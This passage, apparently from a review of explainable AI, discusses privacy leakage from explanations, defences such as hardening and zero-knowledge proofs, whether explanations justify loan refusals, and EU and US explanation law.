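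The paper also concludes that private training preserves accuracy. This held for the dataset with ten kinds of object, but on the house numbers accuracy fell by 7 points at a privacy budget of 1 and by 16 points at 0.5. On the dataset with a hundred kinds of object, the private networks sometimes did better than the ordinary one, probably because the ordinary one had memorised its training pictures, on which it scored 98.7%. The team chose the training settings partly because the attack worked well with them. A more carefully trained ordinary network might have leaked less and been more accurate, so the comparison may make private training look better than it is.

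A lender would probably find it harder to get such good results, because these classifiers did most of their learning on public pictures before any training on private ones, and there is no comparable public store of loan records. Huang and colleagues also left open whether the explanations of the private networks were any good, which a checker would most want to know.

### Hardening the explanations

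If retraining the model costs too much, the lender can alter its explanations after computing them. Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tried this with 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME, they searched for settings that leaked less. For the rest, they altered the scores in three steps:

1. Clip the largest scores to a maximum.
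2. Set the smallest scores to zero.
3. Add random noise.

In the loan case, the refused applicant's chart shows +0.05 for her short time in the job, +0.04 for debts, +0.03 for a missed payment and −0.02 for income. Clipping at 0.04 makes her job and her debts look equally important. Removing scores smaller than 0.025 deletes her income from the chart. After these changes, the scores no longer add up to her 0.18, even before the lender adds noise.

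The paper reports that hardening cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%. Leakage is the share of training pictures that an attack finds while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other pictures. The team measured utility by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, which is a poor guide to whether a checker could still use the explanation. They considered a measure of faithfulness but dropped it because it behaved inconsistently across methods.

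This measure can improve when the explanation gets worse. A blank chart would get a perfect score because it never changes, and it would leak nothing. Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that the noise they add hides the effect of small changes to the input. In one test on traffic signs, removing small scores more than doubled the saliency map's sensitivity. Adding noise alone cut it by 88%, but noise is unlikely to have made the map that much more informative.

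The 3.3% matches the average of only the 8 results, out of 45, in which the explanations became less steady. In most of the others they became steadier, by as much as 99%. None of these figures measures how often a hardened explanation would still expose a fault.

The reductions in leakage look real, but some methods still leaked a lot after hardening. With anchors, which are rules that nearly always give the same result, the attack found 43% of the training pictures on one dataset before hardening and 20% afterwards, whereas guessing would find 0.1%. The leakage measured before hardening may also be too high. When the attack was trained in the usual way, it found at most 0.52% of the training pictures for any of the seven methods tested. It did much better after the team trained it to separate training pictures from pictures of a different kind, so it may have been partly recognising the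 kind of picture.

Hardening often compared well with private training at budgets of 8 to 10, which reduced the models' accuracy by 2.5% to 10%. ProtoDash explains a prediction by picking representative examples from a dataset. Private training barely reduced its leakage on the ten kinds of object (from 14.9% to 13.8%), while hardening reduced it to zero. One would expect the small reduction from private training if ProtoDash goes back to the records, since private training protects only what someone calculates from the model.

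Unlike differential privacy, hardening comes with no guarantee. Allana and colleagues describe researchers still discovering new attacks on explanations, and a lender that has tuned its charts against one attack doesn't know whether they will withstand the next. For example, if the software draws fresh noise every time, an outsider can reduce the noise to a tenth by requesting the same chart 100 times and averaging the results.

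### True rules that reveal little

Blurring an explanation makes it less accurate. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) instead keeps the explanation completely accurate and narrows its scope. This is meant to protect the lender's model from copying, not the people in its training data. A common objection to the interpretable models that Rudin favours is that explaining them reveals the models themselves.

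The Faithful Defense method works for models made of rules. Suppose one rule refuses anyone with an income below $5,000. The lender could show a refused 19-year-old the whole rule, or tell her that it refuses everyone aged 20 or under with an income below $5,000. The second explanation is true without exception, but it conceals that the lender also refuses older people with the same income. To produce it, the software starts with the conditions of the rule that applied to her and adds a few others that she meets, choosing them so that the explanation covers as few people in the lender's data as possible. If an earlier explanation fits a new applicant, the software reuses it.

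Zhong and colleagues argue that the narrow explanation is faithful because the lender could split its rule in two, one for people up to 20 and one for people over 20, without changing any decision. The explanation would then be a complete rule of an equivalent model.

The method was tested on three credit datasets against an outsider who could submit 2,000 applications. The explanations covered fewer refused applicants than the full rules did, and on two of the datasets the outsider's copy of the model was usually less accurate. Sometimes the outsider learned barely more than from the decisions alone. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset. A fast version usually took less than a tenth of a second per explanation.

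LIME, adapted to produce rules, gave less faithful explanations than Faithful Defense. Its rules wrongly predicted a refusal for 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3% of the people whom the models accepted. After about a thousand applications, LIME sometimes protected a model slightly better, because false explanations are less useful to someone trying to copy it. With enough applications, an outsider can copy the model whichever method the lender uses.

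Faithful Defense withholds what a checker most needs to know. An exact rule is more informative when it covers more people, and Faithful Defense makes the rule cover as few people as possible. Suppose the lender's rule refuses everyone who leaves the second phone field blank. The applicant might learn that the lender refuses people with a blank phone field, less than a year in the job and more than $10,000 of debt. The explanation includes the faulty condition, but that condition looks like a detail in a sensible policy, and the applicant can't tell that the other two are unnecessary.

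The method may suit an applicant who mainly wants to check her own details, since she would still see a false entry for a missing phone number. It doesn't suit an auditor, and the lender has less reason to use it with one.

### Letting the auditor in

An auditor with internal access can examine the network's learned weights, its training data and the records of how the lender built it, then publish only her conclusions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proposed this privileged access. It also lets her run the experiments that give explanations most of their value as evidence. She can change one input and rerun the model, suppress an internal feature, or check the records to find out why the network rates people with one phone as riskier.

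Her report still has to protect people's privacy. She can write that the network penalises blank phone fields, but writing that it wrongly refused the only midwife in the village would identify the applicant.

Hospitals and health services have a stricter arrangement called a secure research environment, a computer system where approved analysts can work on health records but can't take copies away. Staff check tables and charts before releasing them. In some environments, analysts don't see the real records. They write their code using records of invented patients, the system runs it on the real records, and they receive only the results.

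Checking outputs is hard because tables that look harmless separately can reveal information about a patient when combined. If one table counts 41 patients on a ward and another counts 40 after leaving out everyone over 90, anyone who has both knows that the ward has one patient over 90. Explanations cause particular trouble because a heat map drawn over an X-ray is still a picture of the patient. It has to stay inside the secure environment, but a count of how many heat maps are brightest outside the lungs can leave.

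Differential privacy works much better for counts taken over many explanations than for explanations of single decisions. If 212 of 1,000 heat maps are brightest outside the lungs, noise of about 1.4 doesn't change the auditor's conclusion. But she has to limit the number of counts she requests, because they share a privacy budget. If she splits a total budget of 1 equally among fifty counts, each gets 0.02, and the typical error rises to about 71.

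Internal access gives the auditor strong evidence, but everyone else has to trust her. They also have to trust that the lender keeps using the same network after she leaves.

### Proving that an explanation is genuine

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that keeps its model secret and has a reason to deceive a refused applicant, because the applicant might use an honest explanation to sue. The bank could make the decision with one model and explain it with another, or adjust the settings of LIME until a discriminatory decision looked innocent, and an applicant shown a single chart couldn't detect either.

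Their system uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The bank publishes a short string calculated from the model's learned numbers, which doesn't reveal the numbers but which no other set of numbers would match. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data. The procedure is as follows:

1. The bank commits to its model, and either commits to the settings for LIME or publishes them. The model's general design is public.
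2. The applicant submits her details with a random number. The system combines it with a random number that the bank has already committed to, and the sum determines which altered copies of her data LIME will test. Neither side can pick copies that suit it.
3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

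Zero-knowledge proofs are slow to produce, so Yadav and colleagues look for steps that are easier to check than to repeat. For example, LIME has to search for the linear model that fits best. The proof shows that LIME found the best fit, without repeating the search, by comparing the model's error with a lower limit on the error of any linear model.

They tested the system on random forests, which combine many decision trees, and on fully connected neural networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. For the neural networks with standard LIME, a proof took at most a minute and a half to produce on a server with 64 processors and 0.12 seconds to check, and was 13 kilobytes long. Producing proofs for forty thousand applications a year would therefore keep one such server busy for up to six weeks, which a bank could afford. These results don't show that the method would be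 practical for a language model, which does far more calculation for each answer.

A valid proof shows that LIME produces this explanation for this applicant when run on the committed model with these settings, but not that LIME was a good choice. In Katakam's two harder tests, LIME gave most of its score to irrelevant inputs, and a bank could still have proved that each of those charts was computed correctly. The bank can also choose unhelpful settings if it does so before the applicant arrives.

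LIME has a weakness when a refused applicant is far from the boundary between approval and refusal. The model also refuses all the altered copies of her data, so LIME has no difference in decisions to explain. Yadav and colleagues therefore offer a version that moves away from her data in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the model at the nearest point where it does. This explanation is more meaningful, although it describes the decision for someone with different data.

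The proof also doesn't show that the model is accurate or lawful, or that the bank has the correct figure for her income. It reveals nothing about the model beyond what the decision and the explanation do, but those can reveal a good deal, and the proof doesn't prevent that.

Commitments would be more valuable combined with an audit. An auditor with internal access could examine the model and publish its commitment, and each applicant's software could then confirm that her decision came from the model the auditor examined. Zero-knowledge proofs work for a very wide range of statements, so the bank could in principle also prove that the committed model would give the same decision if only the applicant's sex were changed. That statement is narrow, but it would be more useful than a LIME chart and wouldn't depend on the quality of any explanation method.

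### A hospital model and an auditor who can't read the records

Suppose a hospital has trained a network on its own patients' X-rays to detect pneumonia, and wants an outside auditor to check it. She may examine the network but not the patients' records. She suspects that it relies on something other than the lungs, as the COVID-19 networks did. She could proceed like this:

1. The hospital commits to the network, so that it can't replace it after the audit.
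2. She tests the network on public X-rays, where she can look at every picture and every heat map herself.
3. She writes code that finds the brightest region of each heat map and counts how often it lies outside the lungs, for each scanner and age group. The hospital runs the code in a secure environment and gives her the counts with noise added.
4. If the counts for one scanner look odd, she sends code that covers the marker on those images and counts how many diagnoses change.
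5. A radiologist at the hospital, who may see the records, looks at some of the affected images and answers her questions about them.

This could give her good evidence of a common fault without showing her any patient's data. If covering the marker changes 600 of 5,000 diagnoses, the network relies on the marker, and the noise and her lack of access cast little doubt on that.

She can conclude less if she finds nothing, because her code counts only what she thought to look for. Someone looking through the images might notice a bright collarbone that nobody had suspected. She also relies on the hospital to run her code on the right records. The hospital could commit to its data as well, which would stop it from swapping records later but not from leaving some out at the start.

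Small groups are the hardest to check. Splitting a total privacy budget of 1 across twenty counts gives each count a typical error of about 28 patients. A fault that affects 600 patients is still easy to see, but that error would hide one that affects four children with a rare lung disease. Only someone who is allowed to open those four records is likely to find it.

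## Whether an explanation shows that a decision was justified

Suppose an engineer reruns the refused applicant's details with an average postcode, and the network's estimate falls from 18% to 13%, below the 15% cut-off. The explanation that the lender refused her because of her postcode is then true and easy to understand, and the 18% may also be accurate. She can accept all of this and still object that a lender shouldn't turn her down because her neighbours failed to repay their loans.

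Her objection is about justification, which means showing that a decision was right by some legal or moral standard. The explanation gives her a fact to use in her argument, but it doesn't establish which standard to apply. The refusal follows the lender's rule against risks above 15%, but it would break a rule against judging people by their neighbours.

Some people use "justified" in a weaker sense. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, a report on a 2022 panel, says that doctors and patients want to know that a model's decisions are justified, where "justified" means that the model is well tested and reliable. By that standard, the postcode refusal is justified as long as the network is accurate.

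### The case for justification over explanation

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that refused borrowers in the EU should get a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. The argument has three premises:

1. Explanation in the technical sense grew out of the needs of developers, who use it to improve their models.
2. A consumer needs knowledge she can act on, so that she can understand the decision and protect her interests.
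3. She doesn't get this from the raw output of explanation methods, or from being told that the lender used AI.

The legal right to an explanation must include a justification. Otherwise, lenders will formally comply without helping anyone, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

The evidence for the third premise includes studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. Górski also compares a lender to a judge. People expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the outcome, not to report which neurons fired or what mood he was in. Philosophers of science make a similar distinction between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it).

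For what a justification should contain, Górski points to guidelines that the European Data Protection Board has endorsed. Under these guidelines, the lender would state which categories of data it used, why it considers them relevant, how it built the applicant's profile, why the profile matters and how it affected the decision. In the postcode case, the lender would have to write that it counts other people's defaults against her because they help predict whether she will default. A SHAP chart could show the same postcode effect without anyone at the lender having to defend it.

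But the third premise is too broad. It is plausible for a page of attribution scores, but people need no training to understand "with $300 more a month you would have got the loan", and Górski's own survey of methods includes explanations of this kind.

Nobody can check a loan refusal the way an appeal court checks a judge's ruling. The court can assess whether the law and the facts support the ruling, whatever the judge was privately thinking, but no rule leads from "unstable employment" to an 18% risk. If a lender could justify its decisions without regard to how the network made them, it could give respectable reasons for any refusal. Its justification is therefore useful to a checker only if it cites the factors that actually changed the result, which requires a faithful explanation.

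Górski suggests that a language model could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to limit mistakes. The proposal is still a research plan, and the lender would have to check the drafts as carefully as any other reasons a language model generates.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a deeper reason for wanting both. She starts from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. Institutions make decisions that shape people's lives, and people need to know the rules to plan around them and to object when someone applies them wrongly. In her view, this interest is important enough to support a moral right to both a causal explanation of how the rules led to the decision and a normative explanation of what justifies it. The refused applicant would learn that her postcode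 raised the estimate from 13% to 18% and why the lender thinks it should.

Vredenburgh's argument depends partly on how much people would give up for an explanation. Suppose an opaque network would let the lender approve 300 more reliable borrowers a year than the best model it could fully explain. Some of those 300 people might gladly give up an explanation to get a loan. The argument is strongest where explaining decisions reduces accuracy only slightly, or where a mistaken refusal does so much harm that people need a way to fight it.

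### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

An applicant who wants the lender to reverse a refusal needs evidence. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence would be sufficient. They distinguish contestation, in which the applicant believes she would have repaid, from recourse, in which she accepts that the refusal was right and wants to know what to change about her circumstances.

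Most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, so Freiesleben and colleagues hold the lender to its own principles. They compare three versions of the decision:

- The ideal decision is to refuse her if she will default.
- The warranted decision is to refuse her if p(x) > τ, where x is her true data, p(x) is the true probability of default for people with that data, and τ is the cut-off (here 0.15).
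- The actual decision is to refuse her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the network's estimate and x̃ is the data the lender has on file.

She has grounds for a reversal if the actual decision differs from the ideal or the warranted one. Their argument that standard explanations can't establish this goes as follows:

1. An explanation suggests an error only when it conflicts with something the checker believes about good lending, such as "very similar people should get the same decision" or "a higher income should never count against someone".
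2. Even if that belief is correct, the conflict shows only that the network is wrong about somebody similar to the applicant.
3. The network can be wrong about somebody similar and right about her.

An explanation might show that a rejected applicant would have got a loan with an income of $3,100 instead of $2,800. If two people that similar should get the same decision, the lender is wrong about one of them. But the mistake might be that it would approve the person on $3,100, so the explanation doesn't show that the rejection was unjustified. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors all have this limitation, and give a counterexample for each. The belief that similar people should get the same decision also has exceptions, since a lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently. So does the belief that a higher income should help an applicant,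 since a very high income sometimes comes from irregular work.

The first two steps are convincing, and the problem is worse for counterfactuals than the paper suggests. Any cut-off separates some almost identical people, so everyone near it could make the same complaint.

However, the paper's conclusion is narrower than its title, because it concerns only prediction errors. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside. If changing an applicant's sex would get her the loan, she has a strong legal case against the lender even if the network's estimate was accurate.

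They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks in the same way from different random starting points, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever decision her data warrant, at least 30 of the networks are wrong about her. In general,

chance that a randomly chosen network is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of (share that refuse, share that approve)

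They recommend telling applicants how much the models disagree. Disagreement would be a good warning that a decision was arbitrary, but it is easy to misread. If 30 of 100 networks would approve the applicant, that doesn't mean her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If her data do warrant a refusal, the lender's network is one of the 70 that got it right. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is correct either, because a hundred networks trained on the smaller bank's records could all penalise a blank phone field.

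Errors in the data are easier to act on. Perhaps the missed payment in her file belongs to someone with the same name, and the estimate falls to 14% without it. The lender can hardly dismiss this result without doubting its own network. To find such errors, applicants would need to see the data that the lender used about them and try some alternative inputs. The number of tries should be limited because outsiders can use a model's outputs to copy it.

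The last kind is evidence that the network never considered, such as a signed contract for a permanent job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with the best possible models, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. That result is an average over everyone and assumes the extra information is available for all of them. But real applicants choose what to send, and few will disclose that their employer is about to close. The lender also has no model for estimating how far a contract should lower the estimate, so somebody has to judge that case by case.

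None of this evidence helps the woman refused because of her postcode if the networks agree, her file is correct and she has nothing to add. The lender made the right decision by its own standard, so she has to argue that the standard is wrong.

### Whether explanations ever meet an ethical need

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, published in the *Journal of Human-Technology Relations*, would not expect an explanation to help her. The paper considers post-hoc explanations of single outputs and argues that the ones now possible never meet an ethical need. It divides the outputs by how someone could check them:

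- If someone can verify the output independently, the explanation adds nothing of ethical value. When software classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy settles the question.
- If the output is a move in a game such as chess, the result shows whether the move was good, and nothing ethical depends on it.
- If nobody can verify the output, as when software picks the "best" candidate for a job, people have to judge the considerations behind it. Post-hoc methods can't reliably reveal those, because networks find patterns that have no name in any human language. Nobody can assess a translation from a language that nobody reads.

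Robbins puts loan refusals in the last group. An explanation that named race would give a loan officer an ethical reason to reject the refusal, but a lender wouldn't give its network race as an input. The network would use proxies for race, including combinations of facts that no one had recognised as proxies. Robbins compares post-hoc explanation to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without letting the two committees speak to each other. Robbins recommends avoiding opaque models wherever people need to understand the decision.

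The mole example works only when the software flags a mole as dangerous. If it classifies a dangerous mole as harmless, the patient may go home without a biopsy, and an explanation that showed the software had relied on a smudge on the lens could save her life. The translation argument is also too strong. Researchers have planted known faults in networks to see whether explanation methods reveal them, and an engineer can change the postcode and run the network again, whereas the outside committee in the comparison cannot rerun the hiring decision with a different CV.

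The remaining argument is a good one against using explanations to clear a model, since no explanation can rule out stand-ins that nobody recognises. But "never" is a much stronger claim, because it means that explanations can't help to condemn a decision either. Robbins accepts that people could identify some stand-ins and look for them in an explanation. Postcode is one of the best-known examples.

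Derek Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as Evidence of Fair Decisions*, builds a case for explanations on this use. For the person affected, he argues, an explanation is valuable to the extent that it provides evidence about whether the decision was fair. He looks for two kinds of counterfactual:

- Something under her control would have changed the result. If she had paid off a credit card last year, she would have got the loan. This is evidence that the decision was fair.
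- Something irrelevant that she couldn't control would not have changed it. If she had belonged to another ethnic group, the lender would still have refused her. This is also evidence of fairness, and the opposite result would be evidence of unfairness.

Both rest on a liberal egalitarian principle that treating people differently is justified only by things that were plausibly under their control. The principle is controversial. Losing a job through illness is outside a person's control, but it makes repayment harder, and many people would allow a lender to consider it. Postcode is a hard case even for those who accept the principle. A well-paid applicant could have chosen another area, while someone in social housing may have had no choice.

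The ethnicity test is also too easy to pass. If the network has no field for ethnicity, changing the applicant's ethnicity doesn't affect the calculation. A serious test would also change whatever her ethnicity had influenced, perhaps including her name, income and postcode, so it would require a theory of what causes what.

### Splitting a gap by its causes

Some methods build such a theory into the explanation. Suppose the lender approves 70% of majority applicants and 55% of minority applicants, a gap of 15 points. Minority applicants earn $600 a month less on average, and each $100 less lowers the approval rate by 1.5 points. They are also 30 percentage points more likely to live in a postcode with many defaults, which lowers the approval rate by 20 points. If the effects simply add up,

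gap through income = 6 × 1.5 = 9 points

gap through postcode = 0.30 × 20 = 6 points

The lender learns more from this than from the total gap, because the two parts call for different remedies. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) defines discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute along causal paths that somebody has declared unacceptable. If the lender accepts the income path and rejects the postcode path, it should redesign its decisions to remove the 6 points.

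The lender can't determine from the calculation which paths to accept. Income affects whether someone can repay, which is a reason to accept that path. But if local employers underpay minority workers, the lender passes their discrimination on. Without disputing the 9 points, a regulator might reasonably say that a lender isn't responsible for wages, or that it shouldn't profit from unfair ones.

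The split also depends on a causal diagram that the lender has to supply. Living in a poor area can reduce income, for example by putting better jobs out of reach. If 4 of the 9 income points arise this way, postcode is involved in 10 points of the gap rather than 6. Past loan records alone will rarely show that the figure of 4 is correct. Whether to count those 4 points against the lender is another moral question.

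### Recourse that people can follow

Recourse methods look for changes that would get the applicant her loan, and the better ones consider only changes that she could make. In general terms, they solve

minimise cost(change), subject to p̂(x̃ + change) ≤ τ

The constraint excludes impossible changes, such as becoming younger, only if someone has marked them as impossible in the software. The cost is harder to define. The software might offer the applicant three options: earn $300 more a month, pay off a credit card or move two streets away into another postcode. If it measures cost in months of effort, it needs data on how hard each change is for her. An applicant who looks after a disabled parent, for example, may be unable to work extra shifts that another could manage. Someone also has to decide whether lenders may ask people to move house.

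Moving two streets would also probably not improve the applicant's ability to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues describe recourse as changing both the decision and the outcome the lender cares about, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it. A method can exclude options like a new address only if it distinguishes facts that cause people to repay from facts that merely help to predict repayment.

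Good advice on how to get a loan after a refusal doesn't show that the refusal was justified, because the advice is based on the lender's rule and doesn't test it. If an applicant's easiest option is to move two streets away, she learns how to get a loan but also has good reason to question the rule.

### Checking decisions against stated norms

A more direct approach is to write down the standards and test the decision against them. Henin and Le Métayer (2021) built a system called Algocate to do this. Freiesleben and colleagues write that people can use it to contest a decision by appealing to norms, and that it generates evidence for and against the decision. They consider the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because it requires stating all the norms in logical form and ranking the arguments by strength.

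The postcode case shows why the ranking is a problem. Suppose the lender adopts two norms:

- Refuse anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%.
- Do not refuse anyone who would have been accepted with an average postcode.

The applicant's 18% supports a refusal under the first norm, but her 13% with an average postcode rules it out under the second. Software can calculate both figures, but people must decide which norm takes priority and whether the second also covers the length of her commute, which the network could use as a rough proxy for where she lives.

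Stated norms have an advantage over the other methods because they put the value judgement in writing, where people can dispute it. A regulator that disagrees with the lender's priorities can object to them directly, without first finding an applicant harmed by them.

### Fairness checks without the sensitive data

To measure the 15-point gap, the lender has to know who belongs to the minority, and often it doesn't. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about ethnicity, religion, health and some other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. US credit rules generally bar lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions that include monitoring mortgage lending. These restrictions make it harder for a lender to discriminate on purpose, but also harder to detect unintended discrimination in its network's decisions.

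Analysts sometimes guess people's ethnicity from their surnames and addresses, and the errors hide part of the gap. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the analyst puts 20% of each in the wrong one, with mistakes unrelated to approval. The approval rates would then appear to be

labelled majority = 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 55 = 67%

labelled minority = 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 70 = 58%

The analyst would report a gap of 9 points instead of 15. Guesses based on addresses are especially problematic here because they are least reliable for minority applicants who live in mostly majority areas. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of ethnicity and postcode, which the lender was trying to separate.

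The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. An independent body could also hold the data and give the lender only the gaps in outcomes between groups. Either arrangement requires deciding how much privacy people should give up for a better check on discrimination. Some of the people who would benefit most from the check may also be among those most harmed if the data leaked.

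### What EU law requires

The GDPR gives people rights over decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Under Article 22, they can usually ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it did.

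The case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her uncreditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. Yet the score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear indications that the agency's account was false.

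The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. A company must explain its system even if the system is complicated. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

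The words "actually applied" matter for validation because they exclude an account of some other calculation, however appealing. But someone has to check that the account is true. An expert in the Vienna proceedings wanted the customer to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year's worth of scores produced by the same rule, so that she could check the agency's account herself. The short explanation that the Court described is easier to understand but gives her much less to check.

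The Court's answer to the secrecy problem is a partial remedy. If a company believes the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case approach. The authority could also use the protected information to check whether the company's account is true, if it has the staff and expertise.

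Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already goes further and may entitle people to try alternative inputs, learn how much the outputs of equally good models differ, and submit new evidence. The right to express one's view supports an entitlement to submit new evidence fairly well. The other two entitlements depend on a generous reading that the Court has not adopted.

Under the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. They can also express their view and request a review. As Górski points out, this threshold is lower than that of Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court narrowed the difference in its 2023 *SCHUFA*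 judgment by treating a credit score as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The Directive also sets a standard for judging the explanation. Lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about the consumer's income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". The applicant who was refused because of her postcode could argue that her neighbours' defaults are not her circumstances. The lender might reply that where she lives affects her finances. A court would have to settle this, but she could make the argument only because she had learned from a faithful explanation that her postcode mattered.

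Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is listed as high-risk, but the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that the Directive displaces Article 86 for credit scoring, which seems right for ordinary consumer loans. Article 86 could still matter for mortgages, which the Directive doesn't cover, when a human makes the final decision with help from a model.

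The duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports amendments that postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for a second group. Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

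Lenders will also have to decide which explanation methods could meet these duties. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability. SHAP got 5 for including only features that influence the output and 5 for including all of them, while LIME got 2 on both. ChatGPT estimated the ratings first, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature. SHAP's 5s apply to exactly calculated SHAP values and are meaningful only relative to the other nine methods, so they don't contradict the tests in which SHAP gave much of its score to irrelevant inputs.

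### What US law requires

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for the decision. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, it must disclose the actual reasons even if she may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

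The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how these rules apply to AI. The first stated that lenders had to comply even if their algorithms were too complex to explain. The second warned lenders against picking a vaguely suitable reason from the regulation's sample form. The Bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

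The withdrawal removed the regulator's published reading of the law but left the Act and Regulation B in place. A lender that can't identify the reasons for its network's refusals still can't write an accurate notice, and applicants can still sue. Lenders now have less guidance on how specific their notices must be, and perhaps less reason to expect the Bureau to pursue them.

US notices therefore have to be faithful, but they don't have to justify the decision. If the network penalised a blank phone field, and this was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender would have to say so, even if it looked odd. The woman who was refused because of her postcode would learn the reason from her notice. She would need to bring a separate discrimination claim to establish that it was a bad reason, and would probably need data about other applicants that only the lender holds.
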